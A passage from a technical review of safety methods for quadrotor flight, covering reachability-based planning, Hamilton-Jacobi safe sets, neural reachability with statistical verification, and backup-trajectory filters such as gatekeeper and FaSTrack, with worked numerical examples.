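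For path planning, Delansnay combines zonotopes with a rapidly-exploring random tree. The standard algorithm picks a random point, connects it to the nearest point in the tree and discards the connection if it crosses an obstacle. His tree consists of zonotopes, so the check covers a region around the path, not just a line. A reachable set can also limit how far each new branch extends. If a moving obstacle blocks a branch, the program removes the branch and keeps growing the tree elsewhere.

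Delansnay shows the simulated trees after 10 seconds of growth, more than ten times as long as Kousik and colleagues allow for a plan. But each tree explores a whole maze, and the drone can start along the first branches while the tree is still growing.

He also flew the planned paths with a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized drone, which went through a two-dimensional maze and reached the goal without touching an obstacle. Cameras in the room measured its position, and the setup included an external computer, so the flight does not show that a processor on such a small drone could do the planning.

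### When the drone strays from its plan

RTD's guarantee depends on the tracking error. Kousik and colleagues estimated this error by simulation before flight. They divided the possible starting velocities into cubes with sides of 0.7 m/s. For each cube, they simulated 64 combinations of starting and peak velocity and recorded how far the drone strayed in each 0.02-second interval. This took 0.8 hours and produced an 8.6 MB table that the planner uses during flight.

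Samples can miss the largest error. Kousik and colleagues prove that this error occurs at the ends of the speed range, but only for a simplified vehicle that moves along one axis with a linear controller. The proof does not cover a quadrotor, which has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Their theorem that the quadrotor stays safe forever assumes a true bound on the error, but the planner in the tests used the table built from samples. Shao and colleagues also rely on samples, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

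The simulated drone followed the same equations as the one in the error table, without wind or wear, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a margin that was too small. The 500 flights without a crash show that the planner handles its margins correctly, but not that 0.1 m would be enough for a real drone.

Delansnay's measurements suggest it might not be. He flew a Parrot Mambo, another small drone, along a curved path ten times with each of two controllers. The root-mean-square error, a type of average that gives large errors more weight, was 0.09 with his controller and 0.30 with a standard one, presumably in metres. The largest errors must have been greater than these averages, which also exclude any error in the drone's own position estimate because Delansnay did not use an external tracking system in this test.

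In the pillar example, the plan with peak speeds of 4 m/s forward and 2 m/s sideways is safe for tracking errors up to 0.23 m. If a gust pushed the drone 0.3 m off course, it could hit the pillar even though the check had approved the plan. The large reachable set describes only ideal plans, so if a heavier payload or stronger wind makes the error margin too small, engineers can keep the set and recompute the error table.

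### Manoeuvres that no plan contains

The planner can choose any peak velocity within its limits, but every plan has the same form. From straight flight, a plan can take the drone left or right, but not left and then back right. The drone can still weave between two pillars by replanning halfway, but the first plan has to be safe to its end, so there must be room to hover between the pillars. Without that room, the planner rejects a route that the drone could fly.

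The limits also exclude fast manoeuvres. In Kousik and colleagues' model, the rotors can produce more than eight times the drone's weight in thrust, but the planner limits the average acceleration in the first second to 3 m/s². A higher limit would allow sharper turns, but it would probably also raise the tracking error, because the drone would have to tilt further and faster.

Engineers could add a second peak velocity to each plan, which would make weaving possible but double the plan's parameters from three to six. Ten thousand samples provide about 22 values for each of three parameters. Sampling six parameters equally densely would require a hundred million samples, and checking them at 5 to 15 microseconds each would take 8 to 25 minutes. Optimisation scales better, and Kochdumper and colleagues note that random sampling often fails to find a safe command when there are many parameters.

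A wider family also makes the set less precise if the dynamics are nonlinear. The program calculates one error term for all commands together, so the set for a single command is larger than it would be if predicted separately. Splitting the set can reduce this error, but it also means storing more sets. Kochdumper and colleagues stored 256 for the planar quadrotor. In the tunnel test, they needed only one because the simplified plans omit the drone's nonlinear dynamics, which the tracking controller handles.

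## Quadrotors that learn inside a precomputed safe set

An RTD planner still compares thousands of plans with the obstacles in every decision period, even with one large reachable set computed before take-off. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also does this comparison before the flight, by computing a number for every state of the vehicle. A positive number means some commands can keep the vehicle safe from that state, even under the worst disturbance within known limits. During the flight, the computer looks up the number for the current state and lets the learning controller fly the vehicle as long as the number stays positive.

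In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used this method to protect real quadrotors that were learning to control their altitude.

### Working backwards from failure

The designer first chooses a function l(x) that measures the safety margin of a state x. It is negative in fatal states and positive elsewhere. For a drone above a floor, l(x) can simply be the altitude. The program then computes the value V(x), which is the smallest margin the vehicle will ever have if the best possible commands meet the worst possible disturbance. For a vehicle that moves in short steps, V satisfies

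V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x⁺) }.

- x⁺ is the next state, after the command u and the disturbance d.
- min_d selects the disturbance with the worst outcome.
- max_u selects the command with the best outcome against that disturbance.
- The outer minimum keeps the present margin if it is smaller than any future one.

The program sets V equal to l at every point of a grid and applies this rule until the values stop changing. The first round finds the states from which a disturbance can force a failure within one step, the next round those within two steps, and so on. With infinitely short steps, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

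min{ l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) } = 0.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, so ∂V/∂x · f is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for how V depends on the time remaining, and becomes zero once the computation has converged. V never exceeds the present margin. Where V is below that margin, it stays constant as long as the vehicle uses the best commands and the disturbance is the worst possible.

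Suppose a drone at full thrust accelerates upwards at 5 m/s² in still air, and unknown forces can change this by up to 1.5 m/s², so in the worst case it brakes at 3.5 m/s². If it is falling at speed v at altitude h, it needs v²/7 metres to stop, so its value is h − v²/7, ignoring the ceiling. At 1 m and 2 m/s, the value is 0.43 m, which is the lowest altitude the drone would reach at full thrust under the worst disturbance. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s, the value is −0.07 m. The drone would stop with 10 cm to spare in still air, but the worst disturbance would drive it into the floor. States with negative values therefore include every lead-to-fatal state and some from which the drone would usually escape.

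### One lookup and one switch

Fisac and colleagues store V and the best command for each state in two tables. Their rule applies the learning controller's command if V(x) > 0 and the stored command otherwise. They call the rule least restrictive because it never overrides the learning controller inside the safe set. The stored commands form a safety policy, which is the backup from every state.

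Reading the tables takes little time, and that time doesn't depend on how complicated the vehicle's dynamics are. A program that interpolates between grid points reads 4 entries for a model with two variables and 64 for one with six.

The rule assumes that the computer checks the value continuously. If the drone in the example is falling at 2 m/s when the learning controller switches off the motors, the value can drop by 1.08 m between checks 100 ms apart, but by only 9 cm between checks 10 ms apart. A real system therefore has to switch at a small positive value instead of zero, and less frequent checks need a larger margin. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) describes such a margin as common practice, because computing in discrete steps also introduces errors.

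### The cost of a grid

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table assumes 100 grid points per variable, 8 bytes per value and one millisecond of computing per point. The one-millisecond estimate comes from Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*.

| State variables | Cells | Memory | Computing time |
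|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 MB | 28 hours |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB | 32 years |

The tiled graph from Delft grows in the same way. Fisac and colleagues kept the grid small by letting the quadrotors learn only vertical flight, which has two variables, altitude and vertical speed. An ordinary onboard controller kept them level and stopped sideways drift.

### From free fall to controlled flight

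In the first flight, a quadrotor had to alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. Its learning controller multiplied features such as the altitude error by adjustable weights that all started at zero. The safe set allowed for unknown accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

With zero weights, the learning controller produced no useful thrust, so the quadrotor fell. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the safety policy commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while, control switched rapidly between the learning controller and the safety policy near the edge. After about 40 seconds the learning controller got the quadrotor to climb, and after about 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following the target. From then on, the safety policy intervened only during steep descents.

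The interventions also slowed the learning. While the safety policy is flying, the measurements show little about what the learning controller's commands would have done. De Buysscher ran into a similar problem with SHERPA. Once the controller could keep the quadrotor away from the edge for longer, it improved faster.

This flight shows that the method can protect a real vehicle from a controller that initially cannot fly. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a self-contained drone, because cameras in the room measured the position and a laptop ran the learning and safety programs.

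### Testing the disturbance bound in flight

A safe set is only as reliable as its disturbance bound, so Fisac and colleagues estimate the disturbance with a Gaussian process, as Koller and colleagues do for their ellipsoids. At each state, the bound extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which gives 95% confidence.

The 95% confidence applies to each state separately, so it does not guarantee that the bound holds throughout a flight with 95% probability. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the bound would hold at all of them with a probability of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. The true probability is higher because errors at neighbouring states are correlated.

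When new measurements shift the estimate, the program recalculates the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound. Suppose the estimate was 0 with σ = 0.5 m/s², so the bound is ±0.98 m/s². If new data move the estimate to 0.6 m/s² and σ stays the same, the probability falls from 95% to 78%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety policy would take over, even if the quadrotor were in the middle of the safe set.

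In the second flight, the quadrotor started with the cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s², then took about two seconds to compute a new one from its first 10 seconds of data. The new bound was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. When the measured disturbances came close to the edge of the bound, the safety policy intervened several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first. After that, the quadrotor followed its target, and low confidence triggered no further interventions.

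The third flight tested a disturbance the designers had not included. A lighter quadrotor flew with a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s², and after about 45 seconds Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly when it flew without the confidence test, even though its safety policy was active. With the test, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow.

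The test used in these flights checks only the current state, so it does not guarantee that the quadrotor can escape. Fisac and colleagues prove a stronger result. For any α ≥ 0, the vehicle can stay in the region where V ≥ α if the bound is correct along the region's edge, where V = α. In the falling-drone example, the drone could stay safely above 0.6 m even if the bound were wrong below that altitude. Checking this condition requires a joint probability for the entire edge, which was difficult to compute in flight because the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 points at once.

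### Why speed matters again

The safety check is a fast lookup only while the stored table is valid. When the wind or payload changes, the computer has to solve the equation again during the flight. This takes a few seconds for a model with two variables, but it could take longer than the battery lasts for a model that also describes sideways motion.

Herbert and colleagues combined three techniques to shorten this computation for a simulated quadrotor near hover. Their model has ten variables: position and speed along three axes, and tilt angle and rotation rate for the two horizontal axes. With 50 grid points per variable, a single table would have almost 10¹⁷ entries.

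**Decomposition** splits the model into parts that do not affect each other. Motion along each horizontal axis has four variables and vertical motion has two, so the program can solve three small problems instead of one large one. The result is exact if the parts are independent or if each part contains all the variables that influence it.

However, it is exact only for the simplified model. In a real quadrotor, tilting reduces lift. At the largest permitted tilt, 22.5 degrees, the loss is about 8%, or 0.75 m/s² at hovering thrust. The vertical disturbance bound would have to cover this loss. The walls of an empty room suit the method because each limits a single coordinate. A pillar is harder to handle because the drone hits it only if both horizontal coordinates are within certain ranges.

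**Warm starting** begins the new computation from the old values of V instead of from l. If the disturbance has changed only a little, the old values are close to the new ones.

If the wind has become stronger, the old values are too high, and the updates lower them to the exact result. If the wind has become weaker, some old values are too low, and the computation may settle on a safe set that is smaller than necessary. The converged values cannot be too high, because the first update limits each one to l(x), the standard starting value, and later updates keep it at or below the value computed from that standard start.

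Grid refinement first solves the problem on a coarse grid, then uses the result to warm-start the solution on a fine grid. Halving the number of points per variable reduces a four-variable grid to a sixteenth of its size. As with warm starting in general, the final result is either exact or conservative, apart from the fine grid's numerical error.

All of this holds only once the computation has converged. Before that, the values may be too high and the safe set too large. With face-lifting, by contrast, a computer that runs out of time can use the result of the last completed pass.

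### From hours to minutes

Herbert and colleagues timed the techniques on a 2015 laptop, solving the three parts one after another:

| Techniques | First computation | Update after a change in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 3.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Decomposition and warm starting | 3.2 hours | 22 minutes |
| All three | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes |

The paper gives 2.7 hours for the first computation with decomposition alone, but the times for the three parts add up to 3.2 hours. Elsewhere it gives two to three hours for this method.

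In a full simulation, where the computer also ran the rest of the system, an update took 206.6 seconds on average (about 3.4 minutes, though the paper gives 3.3). During the update, the quadrotor stayed in a smaller region with a higher V, where the old disturbance bound still held. Updates this slow can handle an occasional change in the weather, but a gust will have passed long before the new table is ready. A single update would also take about a third of the flight for a drone with a ten-minute battery.

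The two-variable model is much faster. After a change in wind, updating the safe set took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for computing it from scratch. When the wind had not changed, updates averaged 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.60 seconds from scratch. But collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took up most of the delay after a change in wind, so the quadrotor could use its new safe set only slightly sooner. Herbert and colleagues did not test either model on a real vehicle.

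### Replacing the grid with a neural network

Decomposition does not work for fast manoeuvres in which tilt, thrust and rotation all affect each other. DeepReach, an existing method for such models, trains a neural network to approximate V. Training consists of testing the network at random states and adjusting it to reduce the amount by which it violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The network computes

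V_θ(x,t) = l(x) + (T − t) O_θ(x,t),

where O_θ is its adjustable part and T is the end of the horizon. At t = T, the second term disappears and V equals l, as it should.

A network can nearly satisfy the equation without being close to the correct solution. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, therefore add examples of approximately correct values. For each example, a program simulates 100 variations of a command sequence from a random starting state. It keeps the one whose smallest safety margin is largest, then varies that sequence again, for ten rounds in total. Apart from simulation errors, the resulting value is never too high, because the program has found commands that achieve it.

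The network first learns from these examples alone. It then learns from the examples and the equation together, starting near the end of the horizon and working backwards in time. Every 0.2 seconds of horizon, the program uses the partly trained network to generate better examples. A final stage heavily penalises the network for labelling unsafe states as safe.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with 13 variables that had to avoid a vertical cylinder for one second. They measured how much of the state space they could verify as safe:

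| Training | Verified as safe | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Equation only (DeepReach) | 71.26% | 1.6 hours |
| Examples only | 42.99% | 2.5 hours |
| Both | 93.69% | 3.0 hours |

The quadrotor is already touching the cylinder in 3.09% of the states, so no method could verify more than 96.91% of states as safe. The combined method therefore leaves at most 3.2% of the state space safe but unverified, compared with up to 25.7% for DeepReach. Without the gradual extension of the horizon, the verified share fell to zero.

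The network has about half a million parameters, which take up about 2 MB, whereas a grid with 100 points for each of 13 variables would need 10²⁶ values. Feng and colleagues do not report how long the quadrotor's check takes, but for a simulated race car with seven variables, the network calculated a safe command in about 2 ms.

The simulated quadrotor is unusually agile because its rotors can push with about twice its weight in either direction, while most drones cannot reverse their thrust. The model also omits wind and other disturbances, so its safe set does not provide the protection against them that Fisac and colleagues tested with the fan.

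### A statistical check is not a proof

A trained network can label an unsafe state safe, so Feng and colleagues accept a state only if V_θ exceeds a threshold δ. They set δ using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a random sample to limit the error rate across all the states the sample was drawn from. They choose δ so that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, at most 0.1% of the accepted states are unsafe.

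In the simplest case, a program draws random states from the accepted set and simulates the safety policy from each one. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the probability of seeing no failures in N simulations would be less than 0.999^N, which falls to 10⁻¹⁶ after about 37,000 simulations. If none of them fail, the failure rate is therefore almost certainly no higher than 0.1%, but any particular state could still be unsafe.

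The 0.1% limit applies to states drawn evenly from the accepted set, but a learning quadrotor visits some states more often than others. With least-restrictive switching, the safety policy takes over at the edge of the set, where errors in V_θ matter most. If a thin layer along the edge makes up 1% of the set and contains all the unsafe states, up to 10% of the states in that layer could be unsafe without exceeding the overall limit.

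A Hamilton-Jacobi proof covers every state in the safe set and every disturbance within the bound, including rare combinations that a random sample would miss. In practice, a grid only approximates this solution, with an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. Neither approach protects against a wrong model, as the flight with the fan showed.

Feng and colleagues could compare the network with a grid solution in a problem with two variables and an adjustable thrust setting. The true safe set covered 26.22% of the state space, and they verified a set covering 24.62%. DeepReach by itself produced a set that was far too large, and none of it passed verification, so the statistical check detected a badly wrong network. A similar comparison with a grid solution is not possible with 13 variables.

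Learned sets can also fail in surroundings that differ from those in training. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests a simulated ten-variable quadrotor among spheres. DeepReach-type networks labeled almost every safe state as safe, but they also included some states from which the quadrotor collided when following the networks' own safety policy. The paper's method does not label states as safe when the arrangement of obstacles is unfamiliar, which reduces collisions but gives the quadrotor less room.

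### When the wind changes after training

Newer methods include disturbances in training. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a network against the worst disturbance and tested it on a small physical car, but not on a real drone. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) does the same for a simulated planar quadrotor in wind. But the designer still has to set the disturbance limits before training, and retraining the network takes hours, so a drone cannot do it in flight.

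*From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) trains value functions in advance for disturbances that grow at different rates. For example, if the acceleration from wind changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre and the drone flies at up to 2 m/s, the disturbance can grow by at most 1 m/s² every second. In flight, the computer estimates the current disturbance and its rate of change, then selects the matching value function. Tonkens and colleagues tested the method on a real quadcopter. It requires a known limit on how sharply the wind varies from place to place, and a safe area where the drone can stay even in the strongest permitted wind.

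Shih and colleagues instead train a single safety policy for many values of physical parameters such as mass. During flight, the computer updates its estimate of these parameters and simulates the policy from the current state. If the simulated vehicle stays far enough from danger, the learning controller may choose any action. This worked for a simulated quadrotor with eight variables. But the computer again must run a prediction for every decision, and because it tests only a sample of the possible parameter values, it may miss the worst one.

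## Checking one backup trajectory with a fixed error margin

A drone has time to make a new prediction before every decision if its designers work out its largest possible tracking error before the flight. During flight, the computer simulates the plan once, without any uncertainty, and checks that the plan stays at least that far from every obstacle. Reachability-based trajectory design uses the same kind of margin but takes its plans from a large precomputed set. The method described here simulates each plan from scratch, so the plan can have any form. Simulating a model with 12 state variables requires only 12 equations.

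### Why the tube contains every reachable state

Let p(t) be the planned position at time t and x(t) the real one. Suppose the designers have proved that the distance between them never exceeds δ under any permitted gusts and model errors. Every position the drone could reach at time t then lies in a ball of radius δ around p(t). Together these balls form a tube that over-approximates the positions the drone could reach. Checking the planned path against obstacles enlarged by δ, as RTS does, gives the same answer as checking the tube against the original obstacles.

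Feedback keeps the tube narrow. Suppose a controller responds to a position error e and a speed error ė with a corrective acceleration of −4e − 4ė, and a gust adds an acceleration w. The error then follows

ë = −4e − 4ė + w.

If the error starts at zero, it is a weighted sum of past gusts, with a weight of s·exp(−2s) for the gust s seconds ago. No weight is negative, so the worst case is a constant push in one direction. The weights add up to ¼, so the error never exceeds a quarter of the strongest gust. Gusts of up to 0.4 m/s² therefore give a tube with a radius of 0.1 m, however long the flight lasts. Without feedback, the same gusts could move the drone 0.6 m in 1.75 seconds, and the distance would keep growing.

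### A braking quadrotor

Suppose a quadrotor flies at 2 m/s and its sensors have found free space up to 3 m ahead. It can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² in any horizontal direction. Its backup trajectory brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops in one second over 1 m. This leaves the rest of the acceleration for the controller's corrections. The quadrotor's body extends 0.25 m from its centre, so with the 0.1 m tube the planned centre must stay no more than 2.65 m ahead.

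The plan is to hold 2 m/s. If the drone does so for one second and then brakes, its centre stops at 3 m, which is too far. If it brakes after 0.75 seconds, its centre stops at 2.5 m, and the plan passes the check.

A quarter of a second later, the drone has moved 0.5 m. If its sensors have now found free space up to 3.5 m from the starting point, the computer can approve another 0.75 seconds at full speed. If they have found nothing new, the drone keeps its earlier plan and starts braking half a second later, which needs no new approval.

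### The gatekeeper loop

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, turn this procedure into a program that sits between a drone's planner and its controller. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory over a short horizon. It may use a simplified model, and its proposal may cross unknown space.
2. The program simulates the drone following the proposal for a trial duration, then switching to a backup controller. It begins with the longest duration allowed.
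3. It checks that this candidate stays inside the space that the sensors have found to be safe, and that it ends in the backup set. This is a set of safe states in which the backup controller can keep the drone indefinitely, such as hovering among fixed obstacles.
4. If the check fails, the program tries a shorter duration.
5. The first candidate that passes becomes the committed trajectory. If none passes, the drone continues along the trajectory it committed to earlier.

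The simulation in step 2 includes the tracking controller and the drone's nonlinear dynamics. A planner can therefore output a path with sharp corners, and the program checks the rounded path that the drone would fly.

The check covers a limited time, but Agrawal and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe indefinitely. The program has checked every state up to the end of the candidate trajectory. After that, the drone is in the backup set, and the backup controller keeps it there. The drone always has one such trajectory to follow if it had one at the start.

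The proof depends on the map because it assumes that any state the sensors classify as safe really is safe, and that later measurements will not reverse the classification. For moving obstacles, the designer has to know a limit on their speed or acceleration. If a person steps out from behind a pillar faster than that limit allows, the committed trajectory may no longer be safe.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate moving danger with an uncrewed aircraft that follows the edge of a wildfire. Its backup is to fly directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread, and the backup set moves outwards with it. Hovering would not work as a backup because, if the fire spreads at up to 2 m/s, a hover 20 m away is guaranteed safe for only ten seconds.

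### Speed and flight tests

Agrawal and colleagues tested gatekeeper in a simulated wildfire mission and on a real quadrotor. In the flight experiments, a pilot steered the quadrotor through an obstacle course while the onboard software built a map, and gatekeeper altered the pilot's commands to prevent collisions. In simulation, gatekeeper ran about 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control. This fits the difference in workload, because model predictive control optimises to find a good trajectory, while gatekeeper only simulates trajectories that the planner and backup controller supply.

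In *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots*, Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) list gatekeeper among the methods they demonstrated on DevQuad, a 0.82 kg quadrotor that can hover for 15 minutes. DevQuad carries a depth camera and runs perception, planning and control on board, using an Nvidia Orin NX, a small computer with a graphics processor. These flights are therefore better evidence of how gatekeeper works on a self-contained drone than tests that relied on cameras in the room.

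*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives computing times in milliseconds, although for simulated ground vehicles without disturbances. It compares gatekeeper with model predictive shielding, an older method that tries only one duration, the time until the next decision. In the first task, a vehicle moved through a narrow hallway with a side pocket, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the vehicle's top speed. In the second, a car drove along a five-lane road. The table gives averages over five trials.

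| Method | Planner in control, hallway | Time per check, hallway | Planner in control, road | Time per check, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper, one duration after another | 87.5% | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| gatekeeper, all durations in parallel | 87.5% | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, the program could choose from 101 trial durations, from 0 to 10 seconds, each followed by a 12-second backup. If one simulation step covers 0.1 seconds, a complete search takes about 12,200 steps, a hundred times as many as a single check. The average time rose only eightfold, so the search must usually have ended early. A designer still has to allow for a complete search when setting a deadline. On the road, the longest duration passed the check every time, so even the sequential search was fast.

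### What the drone loses by searching less

One approved trajectory is enough for safety because the drone can fly only one at a time. If the program fails to find another, the drone loses progress but stays safe. Gatekeeper therefore does not need SHERPA's random search for a backup.

In the hallway test with model predictive shielding, the vehicle retreated into the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal, because the shield checked only whether the vehicle could still return safely if it turned back after 0.1 seconds. With gatekeeper, the vehicle hid once, let the obstacle pass and then drove to the goal, because a later return was safe even when an immediate one was not. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every proposal that the single check accepts, as long as its list of durations includes the one used in the single check. With a short horizon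 or widely spaced durations, the two methods behave almost identically.

Trying more durations does not help if the backup is unsuitable. A drone flying at 5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop. To avoid a thin pillar, it could instead use the same acceleration to move 0.6 m sideways within 3.9 m of forward flight. A program whose only backup is braking would reject plans from which the drone could still avoid a collision by swerving, provided it had enough free space beyond the pillar to stop. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives limits on how much worse the resulting trajectory can be than the best one, and examines how these limits depend on the backup controller and the backup set.

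Some vehicles have no simple backup. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, can circle but not hover. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 80 m across, and the whole circle must lie in space the sensors have already found free. Agrawal and colleagues name the need for a backup controller and a backup set as the main limitation of their method.

A backup can be something other than a stop. Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues use a return to the charging station, so the drone continues its mission only while it has enough energy to get back. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) applies the same combination of a proposed trajectory, a switching time and a backup to aircraft in formation. *SEAMLiS* (2026) controls where exploring robots point their sensors. The usual command points the sensor towards the largest unseen area, so the robot may be moving towards unknown space it cannot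 see. The backup points the sensor in the direction of travel.

### FaSTrack and the worst possible plan

The 0.1 m tube is valid only for plans that the drone could follow exactly in still air. FaSTrack calculates a margin that holds for any plan a simpler model can produce. It treats the plan as a moving point that the drone pursues in a worst-case game. The point moves and the wind blows in whatever way most increases the distance between the point and the drone, while the drone steers to limit it. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for this game before the flight gives a table of the drone's best responses and the largest distance that can occur when it uses them.

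*FaSTrack* (2017), from the motion-planning software library OMPL, describes an in-flight computer that enlarges each obstacle by this distance and plans with the simple model. The computer then looks up the drone's command from the difference between its actual and planned states. In OMPL's example, a simulated quadrotor with ten variables follows a planning point with three. The planner uses a rapidly-exploring random tree and does not need to simulate the quadrotor.

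A calculation along one axis shows how large the margin must be. Suppose the point can move at speeds up to v in either direction and reverse instantly, while the drone can accelerate at a even against the worst wind. If the drone is moving at v when the point reverses, it needs 2v/a seconds to match the new velocity, and the gap between them shifts by 2v²/a in that time. The drone can best limit the gap by trailing the point by half that distance before the reversal, so that it ends up the same distance away on the other side. The margin is therefore v²/a.

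The quadrotor in the earlier example has 3.6 m/s² of acceleration left after the worst gust, which gives a FaSTrack margin of 1.1 m at 2 m/s and 4.4 m at 4 m/s. At 2 m/s, this is about the same as its braking distance plus the tube. But the drone needs the FaSTrack margin on every side, so it would need a gap of 2.7 m, compared with 0.7 m with the tube. In return, the planner can change the path at any moment. If the planner's moving point can also stop instantly, the planner needs no separate backup.

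### Adjusting commands with a backup barrier function

gatekeeper either leaves the planner in control or switches to the backup. A backup control barrier function can make a smaller correction. It simulates the backup from the present state and takes the smallest safety margin along the way as the value h. An optimisation then changes the command as little as possible to keep h from falling too fast, as in Llanes and colleagues' flights, but with a single trajectory instead of boxes.

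To find out how a command would change h, the computer has to know how a small change in the present state would alter the rest of the backup trajectory. It stores this sensitivity in a matrix Q with n rows and n columns, which starts as the identity matrix and follows

dQ/dτ = (∂f_b/∂x) Q.

Here f_b is the rate of change of the state under the backup, and τ is the time since the backup began. The trajectory has n equations and the matrix has n², so the computer has to solve n + n² equations together. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, that is 156 equations instead of 12.

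Kim and colleagues' timings roughly follow this count. The hallway vehicle has four variables and 20 equations, five times as many as an ordinary simulation. Its barrier function took 10.33 ms, about eight times as long as a single backup check. The car has eight variables and 72 equations, nine times as many as an ordinary simulation, and its barrier function took 27.90 ms, about eleven times as long as a single backup check. These times also include the optimisation.

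A barrier function can intervene earlier than gatekeeper. In the braking example, the drone would stop 1.65 m short of its limit if it braked immediately. If the designer allows each margin along the backup to fall at a rate of at most its current value per second, the optimisation makes the drone brake at about 0.4 m/s² straight away, while gatekeeper lets it hold its speed for another 0.75 seconds. If the designer allows the margins to fall twice as fast, the drone can hold its speed for now. In the hallway test, the barrier function left the planner's command unchanged in only 28.8% of the steps, and the vehicle did not reach the goal.

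### Pilots and learning controllers

Singletary and colleagues used a barrier function with a backup controller to keep a high-speed racing drone inside a permitted zone. The pilot steers, and the program changes the commands only if the drone would otherwise leave. For a zone with several boundaries or obstacles, the program uses the smallest of the distances to them. *Response to Reviews on Manuscript RA-L 21-2636* acknowledges that, as a drawback compared with standard backup barrier functions, the drone could not fly very fast along the sides of the zone if it were a narrow tube around a race course.

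Blending the pilot's command with the backup's would have this effect. Agrawal and colleagues describe an earlier method that blends the two in proportions chosen by simulating the backup. This needs only the simulated margin, not the sensitivity matrix, which saves a lot of computation. But near a wall the blend is mostly braking, which slows the drone even when it flies parallel to the wall. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that with this method the vehicle never follows its intended trajectory exactly, even when that would be safe.

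A backup can also be learned. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) starts with hand-designed backups that are valid in a small part of the safe set, then adds a neural network as a further backup and trains it to return from more distant states. The network may perform badly at first without endangering the vehicle, because a state counts as safe only if at least one backup succeeds in a simulation from that state. As the network improves, the region the vehicle may explore grows.

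Rabiee and Safari claim zero safety violations during training, but they assume an exact model without disturbances and demonstrated the result on an inverted pendulum, not a drone. They also account for danger between the simulation's recorded states. If the distance to an obstacle can change by at most 2 m/s and the computer checks it every 0.1 seconds, they require an extra margin of half a step's motion, or 10 cm. A tube check at separate moments needs the same kind of margin.

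### Pairing each experiment with a backup

A drone can shrink its margin by learning about its dynamics, but ordinary flight may not provide the right data. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) let a vehicle perform manoeuvres to collect information. Their program, Dual-gatekeeper, pairs each candidate manoeuvre with a backup that continues the mission without further exploration. It discards unsafe pairs, then those whose predicted cost exceeds an exploration budget. From the rest, it picks the manoeuvre that should reduce the uncertainty most. If no pair remains, the vehicle continues with its last approved policy.

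The program narrows the range of each unknown parameter by ruling out values that are inconsistent with the measurements. Suppose drag decelerates a drone at θv, where v is its speed and θ is unknown, and gusts change its acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s² in either direction. Over a short interval at constant speed, the drone can measure θv to within 0.1 m/s², which gives θ to within 0.1/v. This uncertainty falls from 0.1 per second at 1 m/s to 0.025 per second at 4 m/s. A short sprint therefore narrows the range of θ more than a long hover does, and the backup ensures that the drone can end the sprint safely.

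If gusts stay within their limit, the range always contains the true value and never widens. The proof also assumes that the parameters stay constant and that the vehicle observes its full state perfectly. Naveed, Singh and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor with uncertain drag and a race car with uncertain tyre grip. The quadrotor's check uses a tube to cover every remaining parameter value, while the car's check uses random samples and so holds only with a chosen probability.

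### Robust planning in two layers

Model predictive control can include a tube directly in its optimisation, but this makes the problem harder to solve at every step. *Reproducible hierarchical model predictive control for autonomous and safe mobile robot navigation* (Benders, 2026) divides the work between two layers on embedded hardware. One plans a long trajectory at a low rate, and the other follows it with a short horizon at a high rate. In simulations and laboratory experiments, robots using both layers reached their goals about four times faster than with a single layer, and more safely.

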